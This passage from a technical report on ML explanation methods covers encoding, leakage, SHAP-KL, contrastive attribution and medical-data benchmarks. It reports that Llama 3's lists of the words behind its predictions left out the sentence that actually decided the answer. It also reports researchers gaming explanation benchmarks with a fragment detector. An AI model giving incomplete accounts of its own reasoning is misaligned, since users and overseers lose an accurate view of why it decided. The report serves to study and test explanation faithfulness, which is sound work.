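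P(y | v has values a, E = 1) ≠ P(y | v has values a)

An explanation encodes when the label still depends on the selection after one takes the visible values into account. Without encoding, a reader who ignores how the explainer chose those values loses no information about the label. A selection made by tossing a coin doesn't encode, because the coin has no connection with the label.

One form of encoding closely resembles highlighting evidence for a predicted class. Given the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," a model may correctly infer from "not great" that the review is bad. But "terrible" is more common in bad reviews, so an explainer that picks the strongest single phrase for the predicted class will highlight "terrible", which describes the reviewer's day. That choice reveals the model's prediction but leaves out the phrase the model based it on.

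### Selecting features one step at a time

Oosterhuis and colleagues designed a method that satisfies their condition, called SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion). It works as follows:

1. All features start hidden.
2. The selector decides whether to stop, using only the features uncovered so far.
3. If it continues, it uses those same features to choose what to uncover next.
4. Uncovered features stay visible, and the process returns to step 2 until the selector stops or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

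A predictor then classifies the input from the visible features. No decision used a value that is still hidden, so the selection can't carry information about the hidden values.

The drawback is that the first feature is chosen with the same odds for every input. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that this is unavoidable for a display of exactly one feature if every combination of feature values can occur. To avoid a leak, the chance of picking a feature may depend only on that feature's own value. Changing that value doesn't affect the chances of picking the other features, and since all the chances add up to 100%, it can't affect the chance of picking this one either.

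In a test with ten binary features, Oosterhuis and colleagues calculated the approximate maximum accuracy of a leak-free selector for any average number of features shown. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded that limit, which is possible only with leakage. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten. SUWR came close to the limit without exceeding it. On new data from six other synthetic datasets, SUWR predicted at least as well as every other method. Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that leakage gives the other selectors more ways to overfit to accidental patterns in the training data.

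### Scores that reward encoding

Puli and colleagues describe two other scores, ROAR and FRESH, which involve removing the selected features and training a new model on what remains. The worse the new model predicts the label, the better the explanation scores.

Puli and colleagues prove that both can give an encoding explanation the best possible score. Their example has three random bits, a, b and c. The label equals a 90% of the time if c is 1, and equals b 90% of the time if c is 0. The explainer shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c. Removing the shown bit leaves c and the other bit, which together carry no information about the label. The explanation therefore gets the best possible score even though it hides c, which determined which bit to show.

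EVAL-X does better in that any explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score is free of encoding, as Puli and colleagues prove. But an explanation with a size limit may be unable to reach that score. In the three-bit example, someone who sees only that a is 1 would give label 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. The encoding explanation then has an average log-likelihood of −0.44, compared with −0.69 for one that always shows c and doesn't encode, so EVAL-X ranks the encoding explanation higher.

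It is debatable whether that ranking is wrong. Seeing c alone doesn't help predict the label, so a reader who uses only the value of the copied bit still predicts better than one who sees c. The example also shows that encoding doesn't always exaggerate, since the visible bit supports 70% and the full input supports 90%.

Puli and colleagues want every explanation that encodes to rank below every explanation that doesn't. Their score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X:

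STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I

Here I is the average information that the selection gives about the label beyond the visible values, and it is zero only if there is no encoding. An explanation without encoding scores at least as high as a prediction based only on how common each class is. With two equally common classes, this baseline is −0.69. For any encoding explanation, a large enough α lowers the score below the baseline.

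Using α = 20, Puli and colleagues scored five ways of selecting patches from the cat and dog images. Higher is better on all three scores:

| Selection | Encodes | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the picture that counts | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| The same picture every time | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position signals the class | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
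| The patch that best supports the predicted class | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The picture that counts, without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

The fourth row is a predicted-class explanation limited to one patch. It ties with the best selection on ROAR and ties for second with the last row on EVAL-X. Only on STRIPE-X does it score below the floor. In practice, trained networks have to estimate its penalty, and a large α magnifies their errors. Puli and colleagues warn that an explanation without encoding can then score badly, while a small α penalizes some encoding explanations too little.

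### Gaming the benchmarks

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) tried to get high scores with bad explanations. For each film review, they used only the predicted class from the classifier and highlighted the words most typical of that class. They found these words by dividing each word's frequency in training reviews of that class by its frequency in the other training reviews.

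Encoding counted as detected if accuracy under EVAL-X fell more than 10% below the classifier's own 92.5%. Highlighting ten words gave 83.7%, which was enough to avoid detection, and highlighting a hundred gave 92.4%. Someone with access to the EVAL-X model needs to highlight only one word, because they can search the review for one that makes EVAL-X output the predicted class.

The typical words pass because they are evidence about the label. "Superb" suggests a good review whether or not the classifier relied on it. EVAL-X measures what the visible words reveal about the label and can't show that the classifier relied on them. Hsia and colleagues note that its designers cared less about explaining the model than about justifying the label.

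Ranking words by how typical they are of the predicted class puts contrary words last, so the highlights tend to be one-sided, yet they scored almost as well as the full classifier. Accuracy can't reveal whether highlights overstate the evidence for the predicted class, because it depends only on which class scores highest.

Hsia and colleagues also gamed comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two ERASER measures, without changing the classifier's accuracy on the film reviews. They added a detector that distinguishes complete reviews, highlighted words alone and reviews with those words removed. Complete reviews go to the classifier. For highlighted words alone, the system reports 100% confidence in the predicted class, and for reviews without them it reports 0%. For one set of highlights, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, compared with 0.38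 for LIME without the detector. A developer would have to build such a detector deliberately, but its success shows how much these measures depend on a model's response to fragments that it never receives in normal use.

### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can explain its own prediction by listing the words that mattered. Puli and colleagues tested whether the choice of words in Llama 3's lists encodes information that the words themselves do not carry. Each invented review described the reviewer's day with one adjective and the film with another, and some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment and the important words, including every word its selection depended on.

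In one review, the day was "resplendent" and the film "hollow", and Llama 3 listed only "hollow". When the review ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives, the model listed only "resplendent". Each time, it selected the adjective that applies to the film but left out the sentence that determines which one applies. Llama 3 did this in more than 70% of cases. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the floor of −0.69.

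The lists therefore encode, even though the model was asked for the missing words. The test used one older model and template-based reviews, so it gives little evidence of how often current models do the same with ordinary text.

### Both faults in the four-case example

The analysis below is this report's own. In the four-case example, x1 is a risk marker and x2 is a treatment that cancels the marker's effect. The explainer shows x1 when x1 is 1, and otherwise shows x2.

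For the patient with neither marker nor treatment, a reader who knows the rule can infer from x2 = 0 that x1 is also 0, and correct the estimate from 0.9 to 0.5. This is encoding, because the selection changes the probability of the label. In practice, knowing the rule may not be enough, as it wasn't for many of Enke's participants.

For the patient with both the marker and the treatment, the explainer shows only x1 = 1. It shows x1 whenever x1 is 1, so even a reader who knows this rule learns nothing from the selection beyond the value itself. The selection therefore encodes no extra information. Because the explanation omits the treatment, the reader's estimate of the risk stays at 0.75, although the true risk is 0.5.

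The two definitions of leakage give different results for the patient with the treatment but no marker. The display shows x2 = 1, and the choice to show x2 reveals that x1 = 0, which is feature leakage. But the risk is 0.5 with or without knowing that x1 = 0, so the choice adds no information about the label and doesn't encode.

A reader who takes the display at face value has an average log-likelihood of −0.85, slightly worse than the −0.82 of a reader who sees no display and knows only how common each class is. A reader who knows the rule scores −0.80, compared with −0.62 for a reader who sees the full input. Knowing the rule therefore recovers less than a quarter of the information lost by reading the display at face value instead of the full input. The rest is lost because the display omits part of the input.

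A reader who knows the rule always learns x1, by seeing it or inferring it, and so predicts exactly as well as a reader who is always shown x1. A display that always shows x1 is free of encoding under both definitions because its selection never varies. But it leaves out the treatment and supports a prediction of 0.75 for the treated patient with the marker. An explanation can therefore omit contrary evidence even when it is free of encoding.

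The reverse is also possible. The pneumonia display encodes information about the diagnosis in its choice of what to highlight, but a reader who considers only the patient's height learns nothing about the diagnosis and has no reason to overestimate the risk.

SUWR could avoid both faults here if it were allowed to reveal two features. It would reveal x1 first and stop if the value is 0, since the risk is then 0.5 whatever x2 is. If x1 is 1, it would also reveal x2. All four patients would get the correct probability, and SUWR would reveal 1.8 features on average. If it could reveal only one feature, it would have to choose that feature before seeing any values, and whenever it chose the marker, the treated patient's risk would again appear to be 0.75.

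## Methods that keep or display contrary evidence

SUWR gave all four patients the correct probability because it could reveal a second feature when needed. Most displays don't have room for all the evidence. To include contrary evidence, a developer can change the scoring so that it ranks higher, or keep the usual scores and show both positive and negative ones.

### Scoring by the probabilities of every class

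Jethani and colleagues propose distribution-aware methods, which explain an input without singling out a class. Such a method changes or hides part of the input, measures how much the probabilities of all the classes shift, and favors explanations that keep the shift small. REAL-X is an example, because it is trained to select small sets of features that preserve these probabilities.

SHAP-KL, their own method, keeps the Shapley formula and changes what a subset of features is worth. In ordinary SHAP, v(S) is the expected output for one class. In SHAP-KL it is

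v(S) = −KL( P(class | full input) ‖ P(class | features in S) )

and a surrogate model supplies both sets of probabilities. A subset that gives the same probabilities as the full input is worth zero, and any other subset is worth less. A feature's score is therefore the average amount by which it brings the probabilities closer to those of the full input.

The same score can be written another way:

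φ(i) = Σ over classes of P(class | full input) × [average rise in that class's log-probability when feature i joins]

SHAP-KL is thus a weighted average of class-dependent scores. The direction of each effect disappears in the averaging.

The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so SHAP-KL samples some of them and fits the scores by least squares. SHAP-KL took 6,348 minutes to explain 2,500 retinal images, or about two and a half minutes each. FastSHAP-KL replaces this procedure with a neural network that outputs all the scores in one pass. Training the network doesn't require precomputed Shapley values. The network scores an input's features, and the loss is the squared gap between the sum of the scores for a random subset S and v(S) − v(no features).

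Once trained, the network explained all 2,500 images in about half a minute, but the training took 2,918 minutes. On text from discharge summaries, training took 3,321 minutes, while SHAP-KL explained all 3,063 samples in 1,356 minutes. At those speeds, the network saves time only when explaining more than about 7,500 text samples.

### SHAP-KL on the four-case example

The calculations in this part and the next are this report's own. The patient with both the marker (x1) and the treatment (x2) has class probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With no features, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, and the KL divergence from the full input is 0.087. The marker alone gives 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, with a divergence of 0.144. The treatment alone gives the same probabilities as the full input, so its divergence is zero. The scores are

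φ(x1) = ½ [(−0.144 + 0.087) + (0 − 0)] = −0.028

φ(x2) = ½ [(0 + 0.087) + (0 + 0.144)] = 0.116

A display with room for one feature now shows the treatment, and the reader infers the true probability of 0.5. The predicted-class explanation showed the marker instead, which would lead the reader to infer 0.75.

| x1 | x2 | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Top feature | Probability of class 1 from that feature | True probability |
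|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.028 | +0.116 | x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.087 | +0.270 | x2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | +0.044 | +0.044 | Tie | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.299 | −0.212 | x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

SHAP-KL never overstates the probability of class 1 in this example. Its average log-likelihood is −0.67, compared with −0.77 for the top feature by ordinary Shapley values and −0.62 for the full input. The selection still encodes information about x1, because SHAP-KL shows x2 = 0 only when x1 is 1. A reader who knew this rule could correct the probability from 0.9 to 1.0.

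The drawback is that a score shows that a feature matters, but not which class it favours. In the top row, the treatment makes the complication less likely, and in the second row, the lack of treatment makes it more likely, yet both scores are positive. The marker's negative score in the top row means that adding the marker moves the probabilities away from their final values, not that the marker is evidence against the complication. A developer who coloured positive scores green and negative ones red, as for ordinary SHAP, would mislabel both features.

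The class-by-class scores that make up the average show whether a feature raises or lowers the probability of each class. For the treated patient, the treatment lowers the log-probability of class 1 by 0.37 and raises that of each other class by 0.60. A display could show these figures beside the highlight.

### Where SHAP-KL is still one-sided

Jethani and colleagues expect a distribution-aware method to highlight a suitable mix of positive and negative features. SHAP-KL does not always do so. In the readmission note, where removing a phrase means leaving its term out of the sum, the scores are:

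| Phrase | Contribution to the log-odds | SHAP-KL score |
|---|---|---|
| "prior admission" | +0.9 | +0.054 |
| "home oxygen" | +0.6 | +0.036 |
| "lives with daughter" | −0.5 | −0.030 |
| "follow-up booked" | −0.5 | −0.030 |

The top two phrases are again the one-sided pair, which supports a probability of 75% when the model's estimate is 52%. The mixed pair of "prior admission" and "lives with daughter" would have barely changed the probabilities.

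For a two-class model that adds up contributions in log-odds, a quadratic approximation to the KL divergence explains the ranking:

φ(i) ≈ ½ p(1 − p) × w(i) × W

Here p is the model's probability, w(i) is the feature's contribution and W is the sum of the contributions. SHAP-KL ranks features as ordinary SHAP does if W is positive and reverses that ranking if W is negative. The top features are therefore those that pushed the probability in the direction it moved from the baseline. The treated patient's probability fell from 0.7 to 0.5, so the contrary feature came first. In the note, the probability rose from 40% to 52%, so the contrary phrases came last.

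If one protective phrase contributing −1.0 replaced the two contributing −0.5 each, a ranking by absolute contribution would put it first. SHAP-KL would put it last, with a score of −0.059.

SHAP-KL prevents the sudden reversal described earlier. When the baseline drops from −0.4 to −0.6, the predicted class changes to "not readmitted", but W is still +0.5 and the same two phrases stay highlighted.

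Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP-KL doesn't directly search for the best selection, and that no single ranking can give the best selection at every cutoff. Suppose x1 and x2 together determine the outcome but predict little separately, while x3 alone almost determines it. The best single feature is x3, but the best pair is x1 and x2, so no ranking can produce both. Methods that choose the set as a whole, such as REAL-X, don't have this limitation.

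### Two colours

The simplest alternative is to keep signed scores and colour evidence for and against the class differently, as in LIME's flu example. The reader then has to weigh the two colours against each other and account for the baseline and anything below the cutoff.

One way to set the cutoff is to show the same number of phrases from each side. For the readmission note, showing the top phrase from each side gives −0.4 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0, or 50%, which is close to the model's 52%. But a fixed quota can make a lopsided case look even. If the contributions were +3.0, +2.0, −0.2 and −0.1, the model's estimate would be 99%, yet a quota of two per side would show two green phrases and two red ones. The display therefore has to convey the difference in size through depth of colour or bar length.

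Ranking evidence by absolute size avoids the quota because it selects the strongest evidence, whether it supports or opposes the predicted class. It makes the same choices as SHAP-KL in the four-case example and can use ordinary SHAP scores. However, it fails on the readmission note, as explained earlier, and it also needs the second colour.

With three or more classes, red has a further weakness. It marks evidence against class A without showing which rival gains.

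### One explanation per class

A separate explanation for each class would fill that gap. But for a model that sorts retinal images into five grades of disease, the reader would have to compare and combine five heat maps, and Jethani and colleagues doubt that users can do this.

The heat maps for two classes may also look alike. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared the maps for an image classifier's two most likely classes in the same photograph. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map and tested whether the typical overlap was below half. Most of the five methods, all of them Grad-CAM or its relatives, failed to separate the two classes. A reader who checked the second map would often see much the same region highlighted, and might conclude that there was no evidence for the rival class.

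Their remedy, also called CASE, finds the classes that the model most often confuses with the chosen one and averages their gradients. It then removes the part of the chosen class's gradient that points in the same direction as this average. For a tiger shark, this is meant to drop the marine features it shares with a great white and keep the features that distinguish it. CASE then sets negative values to zero, as Grad-CAM does, so its map is more specific to the chosen class but still leaves out evidence against it.

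Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, object that explaining only the predicted class discards the evidence for competing classes. Their method, ExCIR, gives every feature a score for every class. It subtracts a typical value from the feature and from the class's raw score, multiplies the two results for each case in the dataset, and computes

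score = ½ (1 + N / D)

where N is the sum of the products and D is the sum of their absolute values. If three cases give products of +3, +1 and −1, then N is 3, D is 5 and the score is 0.8. A score of ½ is neutral, and a lower one means that the class's score tends to fall as the feature rises.

These scores describe a whole dataset, so they can't be used to mark up one patient's note. Sengupta and colleagues also recommend raw scores over probabilities so that the classes don't affect one another. But, as described earlier, a feature can raise a class's raw score and still make that class less likely.

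The Shapley compositions of Noé and colleagues instead treat all the class probabilities as one object. Each feature gets a set of proportions, one per class, and together these sets account for the change from the average prediction to the actual one. The phrase from the earlier example adds 0.2 to A's raw score and 1.0 to B's. Measured from equal starting probabilities, its composition is 25% A, 55% B and 20% C. Equal thirds would mean no effect, so the reader can see at once that B gains. However, each feature needs a small chart instead of a single colour.

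### Why A rather than B

A contrastive explanation compares only two classes. With softmax, the log-odds of A against B equal the difference between their raw scores, regardless of C's score. The phrase just mentioned therefore contributes −0.8 to "A rather than B" and +0.2 to "A rather than C". The other phrase in that example, which raised C instead of B, contributes +0.2 and −0.8 respectively. Both phrases have the same score when A is explained alone.

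Contrasting two classes takes little extra computation once features have been scored for each class. *Shapley in Context* (2026) notes that Shapley values are linear, so a feature's score for the difference between two classes is its score for one class minus its score for the other.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, apply the idea to visual concepts, which are recurring patterns that software extracts from a classifier's inner layers. They score each concept by its contribution to the gap between two classes' raw scores, and split that contribution into its effects on each class. As an invented example, suppose drooping ears add 2.0 to the score for "beagle" and 2.3 to the score for "English foxhound". The ears would appear as strong support in a display for "beagle" alone, but their contribution to the gap is 2.0 − 2.3 = −0.3, which favors "English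 foxhound".

Real images gave a similar result. One of the ten concepts that the software extracted for beagles favoured the foxhound when the two breeds were compared, and another that was important for beagles in general mattered much less in that comparison. Several concepts raised both breeds' scores, so their effects partly cancelled out. The model confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and more concepts clearly favoured one breed over the other in that pair.

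Visser and colleagues checked the scores by removing concepts in ranked order for 202 pairs of classes. This moved the gap between the classes in the predicted direction more than removing concepts at random did. They advise caution about the scores' exact sizes, because rebuilding the model's inner activity from ten concepts loses information.

The reader or the software has to choose which class to contrast with the predicted one. Five retinal grades make ten possible pairs, and contrasting the wrong pair can leave out important evidence. For example, evidence that raises A and B equally at the expense of C cancels out in an explanation of "A rather than B", although a doctor worried about C would want to see it.

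### Weight of evidence

Weight of evidence is an older statistical idea that puts both sides on one scale. For a hypothesis h and a finding e, it is

woe(h : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. In the example that Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, give, fever is twice as likely in a patient with flu as in one without, so its weight is log 2, or about 0.69. By Bayes' rule, the weight is also the amount that the finding adds to the log-odds:

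log-odds after the finding = log-odds before it + weight of evidence

Suppose that 40% of patients return to hospital, so the log-odds of returning are −0.41. "Prior admission" appears in the notes of 50% of those who return and 20% of those who don't, so its weight is ln(0.5 / 0.2) = +0.92. "Follow-up booked" appears in the notes of 30% of those who return and 60% of those who don't, so its weight is ln(0.3 / 0.6) = −0.69. If the two findings are independent within each group, a patient with both has log-odds of −0.41 + 0.92 − 0.69 = −0.18, or a 45% chance of returning. In a hospital where only 10% of patients return, the same weights give a patient with both findings a 12% chance.

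The main attraction of this method is that it separates the evidence from the base rate, which is the class's prior probability. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues point out that people, including experts, often neglect base rates, and that many explanation tools don't display them. But in their interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners, some struggled with the idea of a prior probability, although most could use the tool.

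Related findings complicate the sum. If a note mentions both chronic lung disease and home oxygen, the software has to give less weight to whichever it counts second, because that finding adds less than it would alone. Each finding's weight therefore depends on the order in which the software counts them.

When there are many classes, "not h" includes many alternatives, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues rule out classes in steps. An explanation of a diagnosis might first show the evidence for viral over bacterial disease, then for one virus over the others. Their method also groups related features, because people can't weigh thousands of symptoms one by one.

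Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, let the user pick any class and see the weights for and against it, with or without a recommendation. A seven-step verbal scale, from "decisive-against" to "decisive-in-favor", can accompany the numbers. The user decides how much each finding should count. For instance, a clinician looking at a photograph of a skin lesion should ignore dense hair even if the model gives it a high weight. This is much more demanding than glancing at a highlight, and it depends on the user knowing which findings are irrelevant.

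Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, make a similar comparison but subtract instead of taking a ratio. Their method, DFAX, measures how typical a feature's value is of inputs that the model puts in the predicted class, and subtracts how typical it is of all other inputs. With the percentages above, "prior admission" would score 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 and "follow-up booked" 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Subtraction gives rare findings small scores even when they are strong evidence. A finding that appears in 5% of one group and 0.5% of the other scores only 0.045, although its weight of evidence is 2.3. DFAX is class-dependent, despite the word "distribution" in its name, because every score refers to the predicted class. It could not score the four-case example, because the model predicts class 1 for every case and there is no other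 group to compare.

Weight of evidence can also test whether attribution scores are stable. LIME and SHAP rely on random sampling, so their top features can change from run to run. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, run a method many times and calculate how strongly the runs support a given set of top features. For a set of two, they start from odds of 1 to 3. If 90 of 100 runs produce that set, the odds become 9 to 1, and the weight is ln 27, or 3.3. This measures whether a method gives the same result each time, so a highlight that left out the same contrary phrases in every run would score very well.

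### When one class is the right question

Class-dependent methods are still appropriate when the goal is to learn what raises or lowers the probability of a particular class, as in the search Jethani and colleagues describe for molecules that stop a bacterium from growing.

SHAP-KL would work badly for such a search. Suppose a model starts from log-odds of −2, a ring in the molecule adds 1, and a charged group subtracts 2. The total is −3, or a 5% chance of inhibition. Ordinary SHAP gives the ring a positive score, so the chemist knows to keep it in the next design. SHAP-KL gives the charged group +0.09 and the ring −0.06, because the charged group accounts for the low final probability. A chemist who assumed that the highlighted part was the active one would keep the charged group instead of the ring.

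Fixing the class also gives the scores the same meaning for every input, so the chemist can compare a thousand molecules and look for parts that repeatedly support that class. The highlight can't switch to evidence for the other class when a prediction crosses 50%. Similarly, a hospital team that wants to prevent readmissions may reasonably ask for the risk factors in every note, including the notes of patients who will probably stay well.

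The class-dependent scores also contain more information than SHAP-KL's, because one can compute SHAP-KL by averaging class-dependent scores on log-probabilities but cannot recover those scores from the average. On this view, the trouble with predicted-class explanations is that they score features only for the predicted class and then hide the negative scores. A developer can change both practices without changing the scoring method.

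Highlighting only the evidence for a class is not a safe guide to that class's probability, even when the class is fixed. If the software always shows only what raises the risk of readmission, every patient will look riskier than the model predicts. The highlighted factors are still useful to someone who reads them as a list of risk factors. Jethani and colleagues leave open how best to evaluate these explanations, since measures that compare the selected features with the probabilities of all the classes test for something else.

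### What signed scores don't reveal about changes

A reader who sees phrases highlighted in green and red may want to know how the prediction would change if one of them were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the reader cannot always work this out from the scores, even if the display shows all of them.

If a model has only one feature, the completeness axiom requires that feature's score to equal the model's output for the patient minus the average output over the baseline cases. If the output is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, the score is +0.2, whether a slightly higher value of the feature would raise the patient's risk or lower it.

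The theorem covers methods, such as SHAP, that satisfy the completeness axiom and a linearity axiom. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

The theorem also requires that the feature vary continuously around the patient's value and that some baseline cases lie outside the small range the user is asking about. The set of possible models must be rich enough to include any local behaviour of interest, combined with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last requirement.

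Now take any two ways in which the output might behave within that range, such as rising and falling, and any rule for telling them apart from the scores. Let the rule's sensitivity and specificity be its worst-case chances of being right about models of each kind. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves ½ on both measures. For any score and any local behaviour, the proof constructs a model that has both. Two models can therefore have identical scores while one model's output rises and the other's falls, and no rule based on the scores can distinguish them.

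A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In a very simple family of one-feature models, the score's sign disagrees with the direction of the local change between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all tests of whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. LIME and plain gradients, which use only the model's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets but not on the image datasets.

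The result does not hold for linear models, whose behaviour the usual methods recover exactly, or for small enough changes, where the gradient is reliable. The proof also assumes continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete features with more than a few values, which excludes features that record only whether a word is present.

Yet the same problem occurs in the four-case example, where features are only 0 or 1. The patient with neither marker nor treatment had ordinary Shapley scores of −0.300 for x1 and +0.100 for x2. A two-colour display would correctly show the lack of treatment as evidence for the complication, because untreated patients are at higher risk on average. A clinician might infer that treating this patient would help, but in the model the probability would stay at 0.5, because treatment only cancels the effect of a marker that this patient doesn't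 have.

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues searched for small changes to an input that would reverse a model's prediction. On two of three datasets about income and credit, they found more such changes by altering features outside LIME's and SHAP's top three than by altering any one of the top three. On hospital triage data with more than 200 features, changing LIME's third-ranked feature reversed predictions more often than changing its first.

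A two-sided display can thus fairly show the evidence a model used for and against a class but still be a poor guide to what would change the prediction. To find out what would change it, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a model's output responds to small changes in ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.

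## Tests on electrocardiograms, retinal images and discharge summaries

Researchers can grade an explanation by comparing it with evidence that experts have marked, but marking takes time and sometimes nobody knows the right answer. For example, a neural network can predict diabetes from a heart tracing, but clinicians don't yet know what in the signal indicates the disease. Jethani and colleagues therefore graded ten attribution methods by how well their top-ranked features predict the recorded label.

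### The inclusion curve and its area

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a surrogate to estimate the class probabilities from any selection of features.
2. Rank the features of each test case with the attribution method.
3. Keep the top n% of features and hide the rest.
4. Take the logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to the true label, and average it over the test cases.
5. Repeat for values of n from 0 to 100 and plot the averages.

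The plot, called the inclusion curve, starts at the score of someone who sees nothing and ends at the score for the full input. A good ranking makes it climb early. The area under the curve (iAUC) is its average height. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

In the four-case example, the curve has three points. The average log-likelihood is −0.819 with no features and −0.624 with both. With one feature, it is −0.775 if the feature is chosen using ordinary Shapley values and −0.666 if it is chosen using SHAP-KL. Joining the points with straight lines gives an iAUC of −0.748 for ordinary Shapley values and −0.694 for SHAP-KL.

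Jethani and colleagues used 13 cutoffs: 0, 1, 5, 10, 15, 25, 50, 75, 85, 90, 95, 99 and 100%. Each cutoff is weighted by the width of the interval around it, so those at 25, 50 and 75% account for 60% of the total weight, and those at 10% or less account for 12.5%. An iAUC score therefore mostly reflects selections far larger than the few percent of words a reader would see highlighted.

### Why a distribution-aware ranking scores best

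Suppose the surrogate is perfect and the ranking depends on the input alone. For an input x and the selected features x_s, the average log-likelihood over the possible labels y is

Σ P(y | x) × log P(y | x_s)

Adding and subtracting Σ P(y | x) × log P(y | x) turns this into

Σ P(y | x) × log P(y | x) − KL( P(y | x) ‖ P(y | x_s) )

The first term is the score for the full input, which no ranking can change. Averaged over all inputs and cutoffs, this gives

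iAUC = log-likelihood with the full input − average KL divergence

The best ranking is therefore the one that keeps the class probabilities closest to those of the full input, and this criterion defines a distribution-aware method. In the four-case example, the average divergence is 0.124 for ordinary Shapley values and 0.070 for SHAP-KL.

The argument fails if the ranking can use the true label, because the selection for a given input could then differ between labels, and the first formula assumes a single selection.

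The proof covers only the best possible ranking. The distribution-aware methods SHAP-KL and REAL-X don't maximise iAUC directly, so a predicted-class method can still beat them. A poor iAUC also doesn't show whether the highlights make the predicted class look too likely or too unlikely, because errors in either direction can produce the same divergence. In the readmission note, a pair that supported 29% would have the same divergence as the one-sided pair, which supports 75%.

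### The data and the methods

AUROC, in the last column below, is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Data | Task | Test cases | Unit that the software hides | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL electrocardiograms | Right bundle branch block, a conduction fault in the heart | 2,163 | 0.08 seconds | 0.997 |
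| EyePACs retinal images | Diabetic retinopathy, five grades | 2,500 | 32 × 32 pixels | 0.947 |
| MIMIC-IV discharge summaries | Readmission within 30 days | 584 | One token | 0.775 |

The text may come from MIMIC-III, an older version of the database. Jethani and colleagues followed the processing steps in *ClinicalBERT* (Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath, 2019), and their counts of 34,560, 2,963 and 42,358 match that paper's MIMIC-III cohort exactly. They also label the text "MIMIC-III" in their table of running times.

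Only 6.5% of the labels in that cohort are positive. Jethani and colleagues balanced the data to 5,926 summaries, half of them positive, so the model's probabilities are not real-world risks. A 52% estimate on the balanced data corresponds to about 7% in the original cohort.

They also split each summary into segments of 128 tokens, about five per summary. If the reason to expect readmission is in one segment and the follow-up appointment is in another, one is never chosen over the other for the same highlight. The experiment therefore provides little information about contrary evidence elsewhere in a long note.

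The seven class-dependent methods are SHAP, SHAP-S, FastSHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. SHAP-S is SHAP with a surrogate in place of the original model, and FastSHAP trains a network to output SHAP scores in one pass. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank baseline to the input, then multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. The distribution-aware methods are SHAP-KL, FastSHAP-KL and REAL-X. Grad-CAM couldn't explain the text model because it needs a convolutional network, and REAL-X failed to train on the text at any of five settings.

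### Explaining the true label

Jethani and colleagues first gave the class-dependent methods the true label. On all three datasets, many of these methods picked features that predicted the label better than the full input did, as Lemma 1 had shown was possible. The features picked by SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which never receive the label, generally did not predict it better than the full input.

An imperfect surrogate could produce the same excess without any leakage. It has to learn a separate distribution for every possible selection, and it may do this better for small selections. FastSHAP-KL on the retinal images and SHAP-KL on the summaries scored slightly above the full input. Lemma 2 rules this out for a perfect surrogate, so Jethani and colleagues treat that excess as a measure of the surrogate's error. The class-dependent methods had a larger excess, and Jethani and colleagues conclude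 that leakage was probably its main cause.

This is reasonable, but the measure is rough because the surrogate may make larger errors on one method's selections than on another's. Jethani and colleagues also checked that the surrogate matches the original model, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.775 on text. They made this comparison only on the full input, and AUROC depends on how the probabilities are ranked, not on their size.

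Another possible explanation for the retinal result is that the test set has a different mix of grades from the full collection. In the full collection, 73.5% of the images are normal and 2% show the most severe grade, but the test set has equal numbers of all five grades. Lemma 2 assumes that the probabilities are right for the population being tested. When the training and test populations differ, hiding features can improve the score even if there is no leakage and the surrogate has learned its training data perfectly.

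The pattern also appeared outside medicine, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On 5,000 test images, SHAP-S scored higher than the full input when it was given the true label, but SHAP-KL did not.

### Explaining the predicted class

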